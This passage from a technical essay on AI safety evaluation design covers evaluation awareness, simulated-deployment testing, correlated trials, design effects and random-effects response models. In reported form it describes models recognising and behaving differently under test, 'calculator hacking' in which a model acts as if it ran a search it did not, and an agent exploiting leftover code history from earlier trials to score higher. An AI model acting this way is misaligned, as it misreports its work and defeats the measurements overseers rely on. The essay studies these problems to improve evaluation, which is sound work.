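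Barlas and colleagues studied only two kinds of error, outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. Their main version gives less weight to results that are far from what the model predicts. With the suggested settings, the weighting factor for a result three predicted standard deviations from the mean is 32% of its maximum. This helps when a faulty grader produced the result. But in a safety evaluation, the most surprising result may be the one harmful response that matters, so the evaluator should read it before letting the program discount it. This version also uses gradients with respect to the results, which don't exist for pass-or-fail trials, so those trials would need a different loss.

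It seems reasonable for an evaluator who is worried about evaluation awareness to accept the inconsistency that Barlas and colleagues criticise. Simulating models that hide their behaviour at least lets the evaluator account for that possibility when choosing tests, whereas giving less weight to outliers does nothing about results that look normal.

### Testing on simulated deployment

No analysis can recover behaviour that the tests never elicit, so the evaluator may do better to change the tests. In a method that Williams and colleagues published in July 2026, a new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, which removes many of the clues that reveal a test.

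In a test of GPT-5.2, a separate copy of the model read transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations and misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations. GPT-5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment evaluations. In simulated deployment, every measure of evaluation awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

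A test that models can't recognise may be worth using even if it is less sensitive. Suppose test C costs the same as B and also flags 20% of safe models, but flags only 45% of unsafe ones. Its expected loss is 0.55 + 0.16 = 0.71, which is much worse than the 0.56 calculated for B. But if unsafe models never recognise C, it is better than B when the chance that they recognise B exceeds 50%, and better than two runs of A when that chance exceeds about 61%.

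When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where Williams and colleagues could compare it with prompts chosen for difficulty, simulated deployment was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly changed.

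The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, while changes in the conversations mattered less.

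Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can read and change files, websites and other outside systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the evaluator is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. To test the realism, they had a third model pick the real transcript from a pair. It chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, where 50% is chance, once the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

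Outside evaluators usually have no access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data. That may be accurate enough to show which failures are common, but not to check a rate against a strict limit.

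An evaluator could include simulated deployment in an ACE suite by using the search to choose how many such trials to run. The conversations should be drawn at random, because choosing the most informative ones would make the sample unrepresentative again. Even a million random draws would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with tools that earlier models never had. To find these failures, the evaluator still needs tests designed to provoke them, despite the greater risk that the model will recognise that it is being tested.

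## When trials are not independent

In the two-test example, the second run of test A is useful only because its result can differ from the first. If the second run always repeats the first, two runs have the same expected loss as one, 0.74, instead of the 0.568 calculated for the design. This could happen if the evaluator runs the model at temperature zero, which removes the random choice of words, so the same prompt normally gets the same answer.

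A small chance that one run copies another can change which suite is best. When an unsafe release had a loss of 4, two runs of A were slightly better than one run of B, with an expected loss of 0.470 compared with 0.480. Suppose the second run of A copies the first with probability *r* and is otherwise independent. The expected loss from two runs of A is then 0.470 + 0.13*r*, so B becomes better once *r* exceeds about 8%.

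With more runs, dependence can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an unsafe release has a loss of 10 and the evaluator runs A ten times. If the runs were independent, the expected loss would be 0.37, and ten clean results would lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 1%. If all ten runs always give the same result, ten clean results lower it only to 16%, which is too high for release. An evaluator who assumes independence would still release the model. The true expected loss of this approach is 1.44, well above the 0.80 from withholding the model untested.

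Trials can be dependent for three main reasons. Repeated attempts at an item share its difficulty. Different items may share a template or require the same skill. One trial can also change the conditions for another, for example by leaving files behind or overloading a machine.

### Repeated attempts at one item

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* items at random from a large bank and runs each one *m* times. If the results of two attempts at the same item have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average score is

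(*v* / *nm*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *v* is the variance of a single result. The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* is called the design effect. It is the ratio of this variance to the variance from the same number of independent trials.

With 100 items, five attempts at each and a correlation of 0.6 between attempts at the same item, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 500 trials therefore give about as much information about the average score as 147 independent trials. One attempt at each item would be equivalent to 100 independent trials, so the other 400 attempts add the equivalent of only 47. Unlimited attempts at these items would give no more information than 100/0.6, or about 167, independent trials.

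The correlation equals the variance of the items' pass rates divided by *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average pass rate. A value of 0.6 is realistic for agentic tasks. A GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks and always failed another third. If it passed the rest half the time, the correlation would be 0.167/0.25, or 0.67.

The effect of the correlation depends on what the score is meant to describe. If the average pass rate is 50%, the standard error from the 500 trials is 4.1 percentage points for the score on the whole bank. It is only 1.4 points for the model's average pass rate on those particular 100 items, because the choice of items then adds no uncertainty. Treating all 500 trials as independent gives 2.2 points, which is too small for the first purpose and too large for the second.

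When a new item costs no more than another attempt at an old one, the evaluator should use 500 items once each. Writing a new agentic task can be expensive, though. If each item costs *c* to write and each attempt costs *k*, the best number of attempts per item for estimating the average score is about

√(*c*(1 − *ρ*) / *kρ*)

If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.6, writing a task costs $1,000 and each attempt costs $20, the best number of attempts per task is about six. If the tasks already exist, one attempt at each is best.

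Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, for products that have to work every time. An agent with a 75% success rate on a task passes three attempts in a row about 42% of the time (0.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.42). But this calculation does not work if 75% is the average for a suite of tasks with different success rates. If the correlation within tasks is 0.6 and the success rates follow a beta distribution, the agent passes all three attempts on about 63% of tasks.

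The same shortcut overstates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, giving 98% where the beta distribution gives 86%. An evaluator who wants to know whether an attacker would eventually succeed should therefore calculate this chance for each task and then average the results.

A high average can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3%, it will answer the other 97% correctly five times in a row. If it instead has an independent 97% chance of success on each try at every question, it will answer only about 86% of them correctly all five times, since 0.97<sup>5</sup> is about 0.86. An evaluator who ran each question once could not tell these two cases apart.

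### Related items

A response model can also leave out a connection between different items. One check is Yen's Q3, a measure from human exams. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the predicted probability of success from each AI model's result to get a residual. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across many AI models. If the response model is right and the items are independent, Q3 should be close to zero.

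*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports Q3 for five standard benchmarks, using results from at least 3,400 models on each. The average ranged from 0.002 to 0.011. The share of item pairs with an adjusted Q3 above 0.20 ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, to 2.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Li and colleagues suggest that these pairs share templates or topics, and conclude that independence holds reasonably well for each benchmark as a whole.

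Weak correlations can add up in a long suite. If the residuals on 100 items have an average correlation of 0.01, the variance of their total is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, times what it would be if they were independent. A designed suite may also contain a larger share of related items than the bank it came from. Items from the same template often have similar difficulty and discrimination, so if a search finds one informative, it will probably select others like it. To avoid overusing one type of item, Li and colleagues choose each item at random from the five most informative ones.

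In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six accounts of the abilities behind the results of more than 4,000 models on six other benchmarks. One account had a separate ability for each benchmark, and another had a general ability combined with narrower ones. None of the six fully explained the connections between items. The more flexible accounts could still fit well after the researchers shuffled the items between benchmarks, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to which items are related.

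The two studies' results could both be consistent with weak but systematic connections between items. Li and colleagues counted the pairs of items with strong residual correlations, while Hardy and colleagues looked for any connections that their accounts left unexplained. An evaluator should therefore run the check on the items in the chosen suite instead of relying on an average for the bank.

Hardy and colleagues also warn that models derived from the same base model make estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose 400 calibration models consist of 40 families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5 on a given item. The design effect is 5.5, so the 400 models give about as precise an estimate of that item's average pass rate as 73 unrelated models would.

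How independent results look also depends on whether the calculation holds the item fixed. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI classifiers to judge whether responses were unsafe, calling each classifier 100 times on each of 20 prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation between two classifiers' answers averaged between −0.10 and 0.15. Across all prompts, it was as high as 0.69.

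Shared difficulty can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two classifiers each answer "unsafe" 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, and choose independently on every call. Their answers are uncorrelated within each prompt but have a correlation of 0.64 across all the prompts. A response model can therefore treat the results as independent if it includes each item's difficulty, but not if it uses only the average success rate. The experiment compared different classifiers, so it doesn't directly test whether repeated attempts by one model are independent.

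Dependence between trials does matter for evaluators who use AI models as graders. On prompts where at least half the recorded answers were wrong, Khalaf and colleagues found that further queries to the same classifiers tended to reinforce the error. Five graders that misread a response in the same way are no better than one, and a suite that counts their votes as five trials will look far more precise than it is.

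### Trials that affect one another

Agents can change the systems they work in. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history of code changes from earlier trials. Anthropic's remedy is to start every trial in a clean environment.

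Resetting the test machine does not erase traces an agent has left on the internet. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how some shopping sites automatically turn search queries into lasting web pages, so later runs may find traces of earlier searches.

Trials can also affect each other by competing for memory or processing power, and a shared limit can affect them all. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports the results of running the same Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks such as building software. With unlimited resources, the success rate was six percentage points higher than under the strictest setting, and infrastructure errors caused 0.5% of tasks to fail, down from 5.8%.

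Fewer crashes explain only part of the improvement. When the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change measurably because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that limit, the success rate rose by almost four points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

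Rerunning crashed trials with more memory is safer than discarding them, which can inflate the score. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 trials and six of the others crash. Discarding those six raises the score from 50% to 53%, even though most of them would probably have failed on a working machine. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each trial a set amount of memory and stopping it only at a higher limit, with the gap large enough to prevent accidental crashes but too small to change the score noticeably.

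Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, though it has not measured this formally. Even a small effect can matter in a large batch. Suppose the average pass rate is 50%, and conditions on a given night move it up or down with a standard deviation of two points. The correlation between two trials on the same night is then only 0.0016, but with 1,000 trials in one night, the design effect is 2.6, and the standard error is 2.5 points instead of the 1.6 expected from independent trials. More trials on the same night could never reduce the standard error below two points, but spreading the 1,000 trials over four nights reduces it to 1.9.

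The order of the trials should be random. If all the easy items run in the afternoon and all the hard ones at night, the evaluator can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of time. Random order stops shared conditions from consistently favouring one kind of item, though it doesn't remove them. To compare two models, the evaluator should run both on the same night with the same resources, so that much of the shared effect cancels out. If the models run on separate nights and the effect of each night has a standard deviation of two points, the measured difference between the models has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, even with unlimited trials. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the evaluations used the same documented set-up.

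### Adding random effects to the response model

Some dependence will remain after these precautions, and the evaluator can include it in the response model. A random effect is an unknown shift that applies to every trial in a group. In the one-parameter model, the probability of success for a trial in group *g* becomes

*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *b* + *u<sub>g</sub>*), where *u<sub>g</sub>* is normal with mean 0 and variance *τ*<sup>2</sup>

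A group could be all the attempts at one item, all the items from one template, or all the trials from one night. The standard deviation *τ* sets how strongly results within a group are correlated. For trials with an average success rate of 50%, *τ* = 1 gives a correlation of about 0.17, and *τ* = 3.5 gives about 0.6.

Knowing the items' difficulties reduces the design effect. Suppose the difficulties in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 3.5, but the evaluator can use results from calibration models to predict each one with an error of only 1. For items near the model's level, the random effect then represents only that error, and the design effect for five attempts per item falls from 3.4 to about 1.7.

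ACE can handle random effects because it needs only simulated results. For each simulated evaluation, the program draws an ability from the prior, then one shift for each group, and then the results. Searching with these simulations can show when another item is more useful than another attempt. The evaluator must specify whether a copied row in the merging phase is a new attempt at the same item or an attempt at a new item of the same difficulty, because the random effect makes these different.

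Overstall and Woods tried this on their pass-or-fail experiment with four variables. They divided 12 to 48 runs into two to eight groups of six. Each group had its own shift in the baseline and in the effect of each variable, so the largest designs had 40 unknown shifts in addition to the five parameters of interest. The typical size of the shifts was also unknown and had its own prior.

The best designs for grouped runs had a lower expected information gain and a higher expected posterior variance than the best designs for independent runs. The difference comes from the uncertainty that group effects add, not from including the groups in the search. A search that ignored them would have overestimated how much information the experiment could provide. Designs from the normal approximation and evenly spread designs did worse than the best designs in much the same way as they had for independent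 runs.

Random effects also make the search slower. The probability of the results at a given ability is now an average over all the shifts that the groups might have:

*p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *θ*, *u*, *s*) *p*(*u*) d*u*

To estimate information gain, the program therefore needs an inner sample for this probability as well as for *p*(*y* | *s*). When Overstall and Woods searched for the most informative grouped designs, they saved computing by reducing the acceptance test in the merging phase from 20,000 simulated sets of results to 1,000. The calculation may be easier for an AI evaluation, because if each group has a single shift and *τ* is known, the integral separates into one short calculation per group, which the program can do on a grid.

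The evaluator can estimate *τ* from earlier results. Suppose an earlier evaluation assigned items at random to 20 batches of 50 trials and had a pass rate of 50%. Independent trials would give the batch averages a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the actual standard deviation is 10 points, about half the variance comes from differences between batches. With only three or four batches, this estimate would be very rough, so the search should draw *τ* from a prior instead of using one value.

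### Dependence that random effects cannot represent

A random effect shifts the log-odds of every trial in a group by the same amount, so it can't describe one trial helping the next. Suppose an agent can read the work left by its earlier attempts, and each attempt adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on the next. An agent that starts with a 50% success rate reaches 88% by the fifth attempt and averages 71% over all five. A random-effect model would fit this improvement as an easier item or a more able agent, and the error would grow with more attempts.

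The evaluator could write a response model in which success depends on the number of earlier attempts, and ACE could simulate it. The order of the trials would then become part of the design. But the size of the effect would be hard to know beforehand and could change with each new agent. Starting each trial in a clean environment is usually better, and the evaluator can check whether this worked by comparing the success rates of first and later attempts.

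A shared random effect can only produce a positive correlation between results, but trials that compete for memory can have a negative one. If two agents run on a machine with enough memory for only one large job, one agent's success may cause the other's failure. Reserving memory for each trial removes the problem.

Random effects also require the evaluator to know which trials belong together. Grouping trials only by benchmark would miss the connections that Hardy and colleagues found across benchmarks. The evaluator can look for unlabelled groups by calculating Q3 for every pair of items, but this requires results from many earlier models, and those results may not exist for expensive agentic tasks.

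If a condition affects every trial equally, an evaluator can't separate its effect from the model's ability. Suppose every trial runs under the strictest memory limit, and this lowers the success rate by six percentage points, as in Anthropic's experiment. The results would look like those of a slightly weaker model, and the variation between trials wouldn't reveal the problem. Evaluation awareness that affected every trial equally would be just as hard to detect. To measure the effect of a memory limit, the evaluator has to include the limit as a setting in the design and run some trials under a different one.
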